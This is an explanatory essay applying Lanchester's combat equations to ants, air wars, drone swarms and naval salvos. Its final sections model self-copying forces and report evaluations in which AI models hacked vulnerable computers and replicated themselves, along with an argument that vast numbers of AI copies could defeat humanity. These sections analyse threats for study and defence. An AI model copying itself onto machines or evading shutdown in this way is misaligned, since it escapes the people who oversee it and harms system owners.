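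All the Argentine ants died in both kinds of arena, so meat ants in the lanes killed the same number of enemies while losing fewer of their own. The obstacles therefore did not save meat ants simply by keeping the two sides apart. They probably limited how many Argentine ants could attack each meat ant at once, just as the single-file road at Ein-A-Tinna limited how many tanks could fight.

The result does not show that the square law applied in the open. To beat 200 Argentine ants, each of the 20 meat ants had to be more than ten times as effective as an enemy under the linear law, or more than 100 times under the square law, and the victories alone are consistent with either. How deaths rise with enemy numbers is better evidence. Going from 100 to 200 Argentine ants should double the meat ants' deaths under the linear law, and at least quadruple them under the square law.

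The researchers also staged battles in the video game *Age of Empires II*, where they could repeat the same fight many times. They pitted strong infantry called Teutonic Knights against weaker Two-Handed Swordsmen. On open ground, nine Knights could beat up to 50 Swordsmen, but 60 surrounded and overwhelmed them. When water forced the Swordsmen through gaps, the nine Knights could beat up to 70.

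These figures give a rough idea of how much the obstacles mattered. If the square law held exactly in the open and the break-even point was 50 Swordsmen, each Knight was (50/9)², or about 31, times as effective as a Swordsman. Under the linear law, nine Knights could have held off almost 280 Swordsmen. Among the obstacles they held off only 70, which corresponds to α of about 1.7. On these assumptions, the obstacles reduced the weight of numbers but left the battle much closer to the square law than to the linear law. A game's results also depend on its programmers' choices, although the programmers did not write Lanchester's laws into this one.

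Not every experiment has found an effect of terrain. *Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat*, a conference paper, compared fire ant colonies of equal total weight, some with many small workers and others with fewer, larger ones, in open arenas and in tunnels. In the colonies with many small workers, neither the type of arena nor the size of the competitors significantly affected deaths. If the square law governed open fights and the linear law governed tunnels, these colonies should have done better in the open.

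Lymbery and colleagues suggest that invasive ants may do well in disturbed places partly because people have cleared away undergrowth and debris. Returning some of that debris might help larger native species. This is plausible, and the experiment shows that obstacles can reduce a native species' losses. But the meat ants won all the laboratory battles with or without obstacles, so it does not show that obstacles can turn defeat into victory. Ants also compete without fighting, for instance by finding food first.

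Among the conditions studied, the larger group's ability to surround the smaller one seems to best predict when numbers will matter greatly. It explains the meat ants' losses better than numbers alone do, because the obstacles changed those losses without changing either army. But being able to surround the enemy does not guarantee the square law. The termites and the *Lasius* ants fought in small dishes without obstacles, and numbers still gave less of an advantage than Lanchester's equations predict. Only a few attackers fit around one ant, whereas in Lanchester's example a thousand riflemen can all fire at the same target.

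## Aircraft and drones: many cheap machines against a few good ones

Aircraft should suit the square law better than ants do. In open sky, several pilots can attack the same opponent without getting in each other's way, and each can usually see his target. As MacKay notes, Lanchester intended the law to describe aerial combat, though in 1914 he had no air battles to test it on.

### The Battle of Britain

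Johnson and MacKay (2011), in *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*, fitted equations like Bracken's to daily figures for the British and German air forces in 1940. They used losses and sorties, a sortie being one flight by one aircraft. For 14 August to 30 October, the best fit was

dB/dt = −gG^1.2

dG/dt = −bG^0.9

where B and G are the numbers of British and German sorties, and b and g are constants that measure effectiveness. The number of British sorties does not appear on the right of either equation. Dividing one equation by the other gives dB/dG = (g/b)G^0.3, and integrating gives

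bB − gG^1.3/1.3 = constant.

The exponents therefore differ, at 1 for the British and 1.3 for the Germans, whereas the square law requires 2 for both. Doubling the number of aircraft doubled the strength of the British force but made the German force about 2.5 times as strong. On days with twice as many German sorties, British losses were 2.3 times as high and German losses 1.9 times as high, so busy days tended to favour the Germans.

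The exponents bear on a dispute in the Royal Air Force at the time, when some commanders wanted squadrons to assemble into "Big Wings" of five or more before they attacked. With a British exponent of about 1, massing gave no advantage in itself, although the square law seems to support it. Assembling also took time, during which the bombers flew on.

These estimates have weaknesses. The British presumably flew more on days when the Germans did, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two sides' numbers. Losses per sortie were also much lower after 15 September, and the equations generally fit the period before that date better. They fit British losses better than German ones.

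### Other air campaigns

Under the square law, the ratio of the two sides' losses should closely follow the force ratio. In a talk at Oxford, MacKay showed that the force ratio explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in loss ratios in each of the Battle of Britain and the Pacific air war of 1942, and less than 10 per cent in Korea, where he had only monthly totals. According to REF's *How far can mathematical models of war and combat be trusted?*, a summary from Britain's official research assessment, the American airpower theorist John Warden had used an earlier study of data from the Second World War and Korea to argue that the loss ratio is sensitive to the force ratio.

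The overall size of the fight was a better guide, explaining just under 20 per cent of the variation in the Battle of Britain and about 30 per cent in the Pacific. The Pacific exponents were 1.3 for the Americans and slightly less than 1 for the Japanese. MacKay concluded that numbers may give some extra advantage to the side attacking targets on the ground or at sea, but none to the side defending them.

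He found a similar asymmetry over North Vietnam between 1965 and 1968, using records of individual engagements that typically involved no more than four or five aircraft on each side. Extra American fighters tended to increase North Vietnamese losses, while extra American bombers had little effect on either side's losses. Extra North Vietnamese aircraft mostly increased North Vietnam's own losses. On this evidence, North Vietnam would have done better to send 20 aircraft in five groups of four than all together.

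Daily totals can hide the effect of numbers, as they can in land battles. Suppose 20 British fighters meet 40 Germans in the morning, and 40 British meet 20 Germans in the afternoon. The day's totals are 60 against 60, although one side outnumbered the other two to one in each engagement. MacKay pointed out that adding engagements together pushes the estimated exponents towards 1. The true German exponent was therefore probably higher than 1.3, though the true British one was probably no higher than the estimate. Sorties are also a poor measure of numbers in action, because they include fighters that never found the enemy.

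The records are therefore good evidence that sending up more aircraft on a given day did not bring the advantage the square law predicts, but they are weaker evidence about individual fights, such as eight aircraft against four.

### Three Mustangs for every jet

The square law still has a place in military planning. In January 2026, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026). One of the four competitions is quantity against quality. The study suggests that the US military should look for ways to use AI that exploit mass and deception, among other things.

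The study's historical example is the German Me 262, the first jet fighter to enter service. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, which recounts the study, puts the jet at roughly nine times the lethality of the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft. Under the square law, the Mustangs therefore needed to outnumber the jets by about three to one (√9 = 3) to match them.

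The Americans had far more than that. On 18 March 1945, 37 Me 262s attacked a bomber force with 632 escorting fighters, or about 17 for each jet. Such odds would have been enough to defeat the jets under the linear law too, so their defeat does not show which law applied. American pilots also learned to attack the jets during take-off and landing, when they were slow and vulnerable.

ScienceBlog's main example is a future battle between 300 excellent autonomous fighters and 950 cheaper ones, again with a ninefold difference in quality. The fighting strengths are

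excellent aircraft: 9 × 300² = 810,000

cheap aircraft: 950² = 902,500

The cheap aircraft win with about 304 left (√92,500), losing 646 to destroy 300. Kearney and Martin's formula for random losses gives them about a 93 per cent chance of winning, because 950 is only slightly more than the 900 needed to break even. ScienceBlog writes that they win "every time", which is true only if one ignores chance.

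A larger problem is that ScienceBlog credits the better aircraft with killing nine enemies for every loss. If they did that in this battle, they would destroy all 950 opponents, lose about 106 of their own and win. Under the square law, aircraft that are nine times as effective achieve a nine-to-one loss ratio only against equal numbers. Against 950, the 300 better aircraft start by killing 9 × 300/950, or about 2.8, for each loss, and they do worse as their numbers fall.

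This matters for any estimate based on historical kills. If a jet shot down nine Mustangs for each loss while outnumbered three to one, the square law would make it 27 times as effective as a Mustang, and the Mustangs would need to outnumber the jets by √27, or about 5.2, to one to break even. Calculating effectiveness from kills per loss requires assuming a law, as it did for the Japanese defenders of Iwo Jima, so the Me 262's record cannot also be evidence for the square law.

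According to the study, as reported by ScienceBlog, nine to one is probably about the largest advantage in quality anyone can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. One aircraft from 1945 is weak evidence for such a limit.

### What the cheaper aircraft has to cost

A larger force is useful only if a country can afford it. According to an estimate on ScienceBlog, China's crewed J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. A robotic fighter needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training. An air force could also store it for years like a missile, with occasional tests, instead of flying it constantly.

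At that price ratio, 300 expensive aircraft cost as much as 1,410 cheap ones. The table shows how many cheap aircraft would match the 300 if each expensive one were nine times as effective, and what they would cost.

| Exponent α | Cheap aircraft needed | Cost compared with the 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 900 | 64% |
| 1.3 (highest estimate from the Battle of Britain and the Pacific) | about 1,630 | 115% |
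| 1 (linear law) | 2,700 | 191% |

The cheap force is the better buy if 4.7^α exceeds 9, which requires α above about 1.42. MacKay's estimates of 1.3 are slightly below this, although the true values were probably higher. The case for buying large numbers is therefore strong under the square law, doubtful at the exponents historians have measured, and wrong under the linear law.

The comparison also takes its price ratio from two modern aircraft and its quality ratio from two old ones. Nobody has established that a J-20 would be nine times as effective as a robotic fighter. If it were four times as effective, the robotic fighter would be the better buy under either law, because the J-20 costs 4.7 times as much.

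The argument matters more as aircraft become more expensive. In 1979, Norman Augustine, an official at the US Department of Defense, studied the cost of American fighters since 1910 and found that the price of a new one rose about tenfold every 20 years, according to CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law*. If an air force with a fixed budget pays ten times as much for each aircraft, it can buy only a tenth as many. Under the square law, each aircraft must then be a hundred times as effective to make up for the smaller number.

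Ammunition also limits how much quality can achieve. A fighter with six missiles, half of which hit, can shoot down only three aircraft per flight, however good its sensors are. Three hundred such fighters could destroy at most 900 opponents before returning to rearm, leaving at least 50 of the 950 still flying.

Deception counters mass, although the RAND study recommends both. ScienceBlog describes a proposal for AI systems that would direct swarms of decoys, create false radio traffic and move forces while satellites are out of view. If these methods work, an attacker has to search for real targets among many false ones, which pushes the fight towards the linear law and makes the attacker's numbers less valuable. A large fleet of cheap drones may therefore be less useful against an opponent that invests in deception.

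### Two swarms in a simulation

Nobody has yet recorded a battle between two large autonomous swarms in enough detail to fit the equations. Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated one in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*. A swarm of 50, 75 or 100 attackers flies towards a valuable target, and 30 to 400 defenders fly out to meet it. Every drone fires at the nearest enemy, and the chance of a kill falls with distance. The attackers try to steer around the defenders, while the defenders head straight for the middle of the attacking swarm.

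This one difference in behaviour can decide the battle. In an example with 40 identical drones on each side, the attackers spread out and flew around the defenders, who had to turn and chase them. The attackers destroyed every defender and then the target.

Clark and colleagues measured how many defenders it takes to kill half the attackers. If G attackers each fire at a rate g, and each defender fires at a rate r, the number is about

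R = A × G × (g/r)^0.6

where A depends on the range of the weapons. In the general form of Lanchester's laws, the break-even number is G × (g/r)^(1/α), so the power of g/r is 0.5 under the square law and 1 under the linear law. A power of 0.6 corresponds to α of about 1.7, which is closer to the square law. If the attackers double their rate of fire, the defenders need 1.5 times as many drones, compared with 1.4 times under the square law and twice as many under the linear law.

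With α at 1.7, about 1,120 cheap aircraft would match the 300 expensive ones in the earlier example, at 80 per cent of the cost. The comparison is loose because the simulated drones differ from fighters in almost every respect. Clark and colleagues also varied g/r only between 0.25 and 2 and gave no margin of error for the power of 0.6. Over that range, a power of 0.6 changes the required number of defenders by a factor only about 23 per cent larger than a power of 0.5 does.

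The shortfall from the square law may arise partly because the drones have to get close to hit anything. When two swarms meet, the drones at the back or on the far side contribute little at first, as in the crowded battles that MacKay modelled.

### How weapon range changes the numbers

The range of the weapons mattered a great deal in the simulations. As long as the defenders' range was more than about 0.6 times the attackers', A was roughly

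5e^(−1.8 × defenders' range / attackers' range)

Clark and colleagues consider a planner who expects 50 attackers with a range of 6 and a rate of fire of 1, and can buy either of two defending drones. Option A has a range of 4 and a rate of fire of 2, while option B has a range of 6 and a rate of fire of 1. Clark and colleagues recommend about twice as many defenders as it would take to kill half the attackers. By their formula, the planner needs about 99 drones of option A or 83 of option B. Option A's higher rate of fire does not make up for its shorter range, so it is the better purchase only if each drone costs less than about 83 per cent as much as an option B drone.

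Even twice the number may be too few to protect the target. The researchers count the defence as a failure if any attacker survives, but on the smooth curve they fitted to their results, about a fifth of the attackers still survive at that number.

When the defenders' weapons had a very short range, the number of defenders needed rose by a factor of ten to a hundred or more, whatever the attackers' range was. This is probably because the attackers started to turn away at a distance of 6, so the defenders rarely came close enough to fire. Lanchester's equations have no such threshold, because they assume that everyone is in range from the start.

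The same study includes a search by underwater drones that suffer losses at a steady rate. The area covered depends on the number of drones multiplied by their speed and sensor range, so doubling the number increases coverage about as much as doubling the sensor range. Numbers give no further advantage because a search has no enemy on which to concentrate. Drones that shared what they had found covered more ground than equal numbers that did not.

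Clark and colleagues tested no hardware. They describe their formulas as mathematical properties of the simulations, which would have to be compared with real drones separately.

Small choices in a simulation can also produce badly wrong numbers. In *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026) studied programs that plan the best flight paths for defenders. The mathematics is simpler if every drone stays in the model and only its probability of being alive falls. But the attackers then keep swerving away from defenders that are almost certainly dead, and the program plans paths that exploit this. Walton and colleagues call this "ghost herding" and found that it can greatly overstate how well a given number of defenders protects the target.

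They corrected it by reducing each drone's influence as its chance of survival falls, or by removing it once that chance drops below half. Both corrections agreed much better with simulations that removed drones at random. Clark and colleagues avoided the error by removing each drone from the simulation as soon as it was destroyed.

### Weapons that destroy themselves

In Lanchester's equations, a unit keeps shooting until it is destroyed, so a larger force gains partly because each of its units survives longer. A drone that explodes on its target attacks only once, so it cannot gain from surviving longer.

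If each one-way drone has a probability p of destroying a target, N drones destroy about pN targets. A force's strength then grows only in proportion to its numbers, as under the linear law. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College article, cites a Russian claim that 77.7 per cent of Lancet attack drones were hitting their targets by mid-2024. If that were accurate, 100 Lancets would make about 78 hits and 200 would make about 155.

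When several drones attack the same target, each extra drone adds less. If one drone has a 30 per cent chance of destroying a tank, two have a 51 per cent chance and five have an 83 per cent chance. Five drones sent at five different tanks would destroy 1.5 on average, so an attacker with enough targets should spread its drones out.

Air defences can change the result in either direction, depending on whether they stop a fixed share of the drones or a fixed number. Suppose a defence stops 80 out of 100 drones. If it always stops 80 per cent, as a jammer that affects every drone equally might, then 200 drones get 40 through instead of 20. If it has only 80 interceptors and each of them hits, 200 drones get 120 through, six times as many as 100 drones would.

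### Hughes's salvo model

Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, developed equations for this second case. His salvo model describes warships that fire missiles in bursts while trying to shoot down the enemy's. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, another Army War College article, uses the model alongside Lanchester's laws to explain the role of drones in the Russia-Ukraine war.

Suppose each red ship fires s_R accurate missiles in a salvo, can shoot down d_R incoming ones, and goes out of action after h_R hits. With the same letters for green, the losses from one exchange are

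green ships lost = (s_R R − d_G G) / h_G

red ships lost = (s_G G − d_R R) / h_R

If the answer is negative, the defence has stopped everything and the loss is zero. A side also cannot lose more ships than it has.

In this example, every ship fires four missiles, shoots down three incoming ones and is lost after two hits. When ten ships fight ten, each side fires 40 missiles and stops 30, so each loses (40 − 30)/2 = 5 ships. When ten fight eight, the smaller side loses all its ships, (40 − 24)/2 = 8, and the larger side loses (32 − 30)/2 = 1. The larger side keeps nine ships, compared with the six it would have left after a fight to the finish under the square law.

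The advantage is so large because extra ships add to both attack and defence, and only the missiles in excess of the defence do any damage. Against seven ships, the ten-ship fleet would lose nothing. With weak defences, the model behaves more like the square law. If neither side can shoot down missiles, the two sides lose equal shares of their fleets when s_R h_R R² = s_G h_G G².

An outnumbered side also has difficulty making up for its smaller numbers with quality. To lose the same share of its fleet as an enemy with twice as many ships, it can double each ship's missiles, defences and ability to absorb hits. Doubling only the missiles is not enough. In the example, five ships that fire eight missiles each, with ordinary defences, would launch 40 at ten enemies and sink five of them. But the ten enemies would also launch 40, and the five ships could stop only 15 of those, so all five would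 sink.

The model assumes that both sides fire at the same moment and that every missile and interceptor goes to the right place. In practice, a side that finds the other first can also fire first. If five of these ships fire first at eight, they still do no damage, because the eight can stop 24 missiles and the five fire only 20. Seven ships firing first would get four missiles through and sink two ships, leaving six to fire back.

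### Drone losses in current wars

For air defences, running out of affordable interceptors may be a bigger risk than being overwhelmed by one attack. EurAsian Times, drawing on the wars in Ukraine and Iran, puts the price of a Patriot interceptor at about $4 million and notes that defenders often use them against mass-produced Shahed drones. Common estimates of a Shahed's price run from $20,000 to $50,000, so one interceptor costs as much as 80 to 200 drones. A defender who stops every drone this way can still run out of money before the attacker does. This comparison leaves out the value of the drone's target, which may be worth more than the interceptor. The price ratio is also much better for a defender with cheap guns or interceptor drones.

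Small attack drones at the front have a lower success rate than Russia claimed for the Lancet. The Royal United Services Institute, a defence research institute in London, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones (small drones that an operator steers through a camera) failed to reach their targets. Each hit therefore took 2.5 to 5 drones on average, and many hits on armoured vehicles did not destroy them. Even so, the institute credited small drones with 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed.

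Such figures fit the idea of a fixed yield per weapon, but testing it would require knowing whether success rates stayed the same on days when Ukraine launched more drones. Jamming, bad weather and faulty parts probably stop a fairly constant share of drones, which would make hits rise in proportion to launches. But extra drones add fewer hits if operators have to take turns because their radio signals interfere.

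Drone losses are also a misleading measure of who is winning. A one-way drone is lost whether it hits or misses, so a higher success rate does not reduce losses. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* recommends using cost per effect to choose weapons. For a drone, that is roughly its price divided by its probability of success. A $500 drone that works a quarter of the time therefore costs $2,000 per target, the same as a $1,000 drone that works half the time.

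One can also count the crews instead of the drones. A crew that launches many drones a day resembles one of Lanchester's riflemen, with drones as its bullets, and it keeps fighting until the enemy finds it. If both sides could see each other's crews and strike them at will, the square law could apply to the crews, even though each drone can attack only once. In practice, crews hide, which brings the fight closer to the linear law. The time needed to train crews also limits their number, and software that can fly the drones would remove that limit.

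## Forces that copy themselves while they fight

In Lanchester's equations, both forces can only shrink. Real armies receive reinforcements. Software that can copy itself is a more extreme case, because every copy can make more copies. With either kind of growth, a side needs fewer units at the start.

The simplest change to the square law is a constant stream of arrivals, like the term that Engel added for the American landings on Iwo Jima. If P red units arrive per day and each green unit has effectiveness g, the arrivals replace the losses that P/g greens cause. For example, if each unit on either side destroys 0.1 enemies per day and five reds arrive daily, the arrivals replace the losses that 50 greens cause, so red needs only 50 units to break even against 100 greens.

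MacKay notes that the equations are still easy to solve if a force also grows in proportion to its own size. Unlike a constant supply, this growth adds more units per day as the force gets larger.

### Malware that spreads during a battle

Schramm and Gaver (2013), in *Lanchester for Cyber*, combined the square law with the standard epidemic model. In their model, malware multiplies, while the number of soldiers and vehicles can only fall. An infected unit stays in the battle but fights less effectively.

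Yildiz (2014), in *Modeling the Effects of Cyber Operations on Kinetic Battles*, sets out the equations in full. A blue force of B units consists of V vulnerable units, I infected ones and F that already have a patch (a software fix that makes them immune). The red force, R, has no infection. With some of the letters changed, the equations are

dV/dt = −sVI − cVF − rR × V/B

dI/dt = sVI − cIF − rR × I/B

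dF/dt = cVF + cIF − rR × F/B

dR/dt = −b(V + F) − b′I

Here s is the rate at which malware spreads from infected to vulnerable units, and c is the rate at which patched units pass the patch on to others. Red's effectiveness is r, a healthy blue unit's is b, and an infected blue unit's is b′, which is lower than b. The last term in each of the first three equations divides blue's combat losses among the three groups in proportion to their size.

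Adding those three equations gives dB/dt = −rR, which is ordinary aimed fire. The infection changes only blue's average effectiveness, which falls from b to

b − (b − b′) × I/B

Under the square law, reducing every unit's effectiveness by a given share does less damage than destroying the same share of the force. If malware infects every blue unit and removes 90 per cent of its effectiveness, blue keeps a tenth of its fighting strength. Destroying about 68 per cent of the units would have the same effect.

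Leaving combat losses aside, the infection grows as long as sV is greater than cF. If malware and patch spread equally fast, the number of infected units peaks after a time of about

ln(V₀/F₀) / (sB₀)

Giving the patch a head start can therefore stop an outbreak. If a force of 1,000 starts with 50 patched units and one infected unit, and both spread at the same rate, at most about five units are infected at once.

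In Yildiz's simulations, the malware spreads ten times as fast as the patch. Two equal forces of 1,000 units destroy each other if neither is infected, but if one side starts with a single infected unit, that side clearly loses. Starting with 50 or even 500 infected units makes little difference, because the malware reaches most of the force early in the battle anyway.

For the same reason, speeding up patching helps more than slowing down the malware. In one example, both sides start with one infected unit and one side is 13 per cent larger. The larger side wins easily, but if it patches its units 45 per cent more slowly, the battle is a draw. In another, a force more than twice as effective as its enemy when healthy loses because of an infection. It would have won if it had patched its units 50 per cent faster.

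These results depend on the malware spreading about as fast as the battle unfolds. Yildiz points out that if the two speeds differ too much, the infection either decides the battle or has no effect on it, whatever the exact rates. Schramm and Gaver derived a rule for when an analyst needs to model the spread explicitly. Another limitation is that only patched units can pass on the patch, so a force that starts with no patched units can never recover.

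Yildiz also asked whether a force weakened by malware should call for technicians or more soldiers. He concluded that reinforcements equal to 10 per cent of the force are better only if repairs would raise its effectiveness by less than 1 per cent. That 1 per cent is 0.1², which treats the reinforcements as if they fought a separate battle. Under the square law, they join the existing force and raise its fighting strength by 1.1² − 1, or 21 per cent, so repair is better only if it raises effectiveness by more than 21 per cent.

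*Malware Epidemic Effects in a Lanchester Conflict Model* (Draeger and Öttl, 2018) simulates battles under randomly chosen conditions, with both sides using malware. Malware reversed the outcome in a significant fraction of them. Attackers did not always do best with the most aggressive malware, nor defenders by patching as early as possible. The fraction of reversals is uncertain because the equations calculate losses separately for vulnerable, infected and patched units. With the square law's exponents, each group suffers the full effect of the enemy's fire, so a force with units in all three groups loses three times as many as it should.

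### When the fighters copy themselves

Now suppose the fighters multiply. Let A be the number of units in a force that copies itself at a rate γ, and H the number in an enemy force that cannot. With aimed fire on both sides,

dA/dt = γA − hH

dH/dt = −aA

where a and h are the effectiveness of each side's units. This is an illustration that nobody has fitted to a real conflict.

The winner depends on the force ratio, x = A/H. It changes at the rate

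dx/dt = ax² + γx − h

The first term comes from the enemy's losses, the second from copying, and the third from the copying force's own losses. If ax² + γx is greater than h, the ratio rises, which makes the first two terms larger still, so it keeps rising until the enemy has nobody left. If ax² + γx is smaller than h, the ratio falls until the copies are gone. Setting the expression to zero and solving the quadratic gives the break-even ratio:

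A/H = 2h / (γ + √(γ² + 4ah))

Without copying, γ is zero and the break-even ratio becomes √(h/a), as under the square law. With very fast copying, the ratio is roughly h/γ, where the force makes new copies as fast as the enemy destroys old ones. The outcome then depends mostly on the rates of copying and destruction, and hardly at all on how effectively the copies fight.

Suppose a and h are both 0.1 per day, so each unit destroys one enemy every ten days. In the last column of the table, a unit has to stop fighting while it copies itself.

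| Doubling time | Break-even ratio | Break-even ratio if units cannot copy and fight at once |
|---|---|---|
| No copying | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten days | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Three days | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| One day | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| One hour | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Without copying, the force needs as many units as its enemy. If it doubles every ten days, it needs about 71 per cent as many, and if it doubles daily, about 14 per cent. But if units cannot fight while they copy themselves, copying helps at these rates only if the force can double in less than about seven days.

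By the same equation, the enemy needs an effectiveness of h = ax² + γx to break even. With equal numbers, that is 1.7 times the copies' effectiveness if the copies double every ten days, and about eight times if they double daily.

Copies that hide gain even more. Suppose the enemy has to search for them, so that each enemy unit destroys a fixed fraction f of the copies per day, as in Deitchman's model of an ambush. The copying force then wins if

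aA > ½f(H − γ/f)²

as long as H is greater than γ/f. Copying therefore has the same effect as removing γ/f units from the enemy's side. If f is 0.001, 100 enemies are an even match for 50 hidden units that cannot copy themselves, but for only about five that double every ten days.

In the equations, even one copy will eventually win if there are fewer than γ/f enemies, about 69 in this example. In reality the enemy might find it before it multiplies. Against 50 enemies, a single copy and all its descendants would die out about 72 per cent of the time.

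### What removes the advantage

Suppose 20 units that double daily fight 100 enemies in the open, again with a and h at 0.1. They start above the threshold of 14 and win in about seven days, ending with about 660 units.

Software needs computers to run on, which limits how many copies a force can have. If there is room for only 50 copies, but the computers survive when the enemy deletes a copy, the force fills them, quickly replaces its losses, and still wins in about 21 days. If the enemy destroys the computer along with the copy, the force loses. It runs out of spare computers in less than two days, with about 33 copies left against 96 enemies. From then on it can only shrink, and the ordinary square law applies. The enemy therefore gains much more from destroying or keeping control of the hardware than from deleting copies.

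A delay before new copies can fight is also dangerous for a small force. The 100 enemies destroy the original 20 units in about two days, and in that time the 20 can start only about 14 copies. If the copies take longer than two days to become ready, they arrive too late to help the original units and are too few to win on their own.

The other side may also produce more units. If its numbers grow at a rate ρ in proportion to its size, only the difference γ − ρ affects the break-even ratio, so equal growth rates restore the square law exactly. A constant supply of P units per day is much weaker against fast copying. If x* is the break-even ratio without the supply, the copying force now needs

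A = x*H + Px*²/h

The enemy could instead destroy many copies at once by cutting off a data centre or exploiting a flaw that all the copies share. The table shows what production and a single strike achieve for 100 enemies fighting copies with different doubling times.

| Doubling time | Copies needed to break even | Copies needed if ten enemies arrive per day | Share of 200 copies a strike must destroy |
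|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| Ten days | 71 | 122 | 64% |
| Three days | 37 | 51 | 81% |
| One day | 14 | 16 | 93% |

Adding ten fighters a day hardly helps against a force that doubles daily, and a strike has to destroy almost all of the copies. If it destroys 90 per cent and nobody follows it up, the rest grow back to the original number in just over three days. The same strike is more likely to succeed early, when fewer copies have to be destroyed to bring the force below the threshold.

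### Tests of whether AI models can copy themselves

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether AI models could copy themselves. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that 11 of 32 systems did so from start to finish, including some with only 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called its weights). The same year, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks. The models succeeded at many of the component tasks, but the researchers concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. The findings may differ partly because RepliBench includes demanding tasks, such as obtaining money and computing power and keeping copies running for long periods.

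AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on them less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. Models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on computers and staying there. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a model would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing.

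In May 2026, the American group Palisade Research published tests in which AI models had to break into computers with deliberate security flaws and start working copies of themselves there. Min (2026) reports in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's small Qwen3.6-27B model each succeeded 33 per cent of the time. A year earlier, the best result was about 6 per cent.

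Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The 81 per cent therefore measures how often a strong model succeeded in installing a weaker one, which would then have to make any further copies at its own lower success rate.

Qwen3.6-27B also spread through a chain of computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, taking about 50 minutes per copy. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a simulation based on the measured times and success rates, in which Claude Opus made 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. With a and h still at 0.1 per day, about five copies would be enough to match 1,000 opponents.

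However, the simulation assumes an endless supply of computers as vulnerable as those in the tests, and the researchers called its result an upper limit. They had also told the models which machines to attack. In practice, a model would have to find vulnerable machines itself, and the supply would shrink as it took them over and as owners fixed the flaws. Such an outbreak would look more like the epidemic in Schramm and Gaver's model than like unlimited doubling. Its size would depend heavily on how quickly defenders applied patches, which AI can also help them do faster.

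The tests measure how fast a model can copy itself when someone tells it to, which gives an estimate of γ under easy conditions. They do not measure how much harm each copy could do or how fast defenders could remove it, both of which the equations require, so nobody can calculate a real break-even ratio from them.

### What each copy runs on

The hardware a copy needs depends mainly on the model's size. Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single high-end graphics processor, which most home and office computers lack. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the weight file in the Palisade tests was about 119 gigabytes. Sending that much data takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, or more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. Experts told Live Science that transfers of this size would probably look suspicious on a monitored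 network. One of them, Jeff Watkins, thought the most powerful models currently need too many resources to be copied this way.

Smaller models could run on hardware that is far more common. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic in October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimated that small models might be only months away from spreading across cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes and smart ovens. In tests, a model with nine billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole process under simplified conditions, and Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same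 rate.

They thought such a program would be hard to shut down, because it would have no central off switch, but that it might take days to double. At a doubling time of three days, the break-even ratio in the illustration is 0.37, compared with the 0.005 that corresponds to Palisade's simulation. Moving to cheap devices would therefore give a self-copying model more room to grow and defenders more time to respond.

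Critics objected that these experiments do not show self-replication. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports their complaint that the controlling model ran elsewhere, and Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests removed some security steps. The results are therefore stronger evidence that small models can run on cheap hardware than that they could take over that hardware against its owners' will.

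In one experiment, researchers ran one small model across 15 television boxes. If every copy needed 15 boxes, 15,000 captured boxes would run only 1,000 copies, and each doubling would require 15 new boxes for every existing copy. Counting captured boxes would then overstate the size of the force by a factor of 15.

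## Would AI copies outweigh people by numbers?

If software can multiply, its numbers alone might make it dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, then helping to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued this in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes. Most earlier writers had worried about an AI far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky thought AI systems no cleverer than people could also defeat humanity if they cooperated, because there could be so many of them. He set aside the question of why they would want to.

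### From one trained model to hundreds of millions of copies

The argument depends on the fact that training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computation human-level AI might need. He assumed that training the first such model takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then provide

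10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of running time, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky treated this as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so there might soon be billions. He thought AI systems with human-like skills and a population comparable to humanity's would threaten civilisation, whichever companies or governments built them: "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans."

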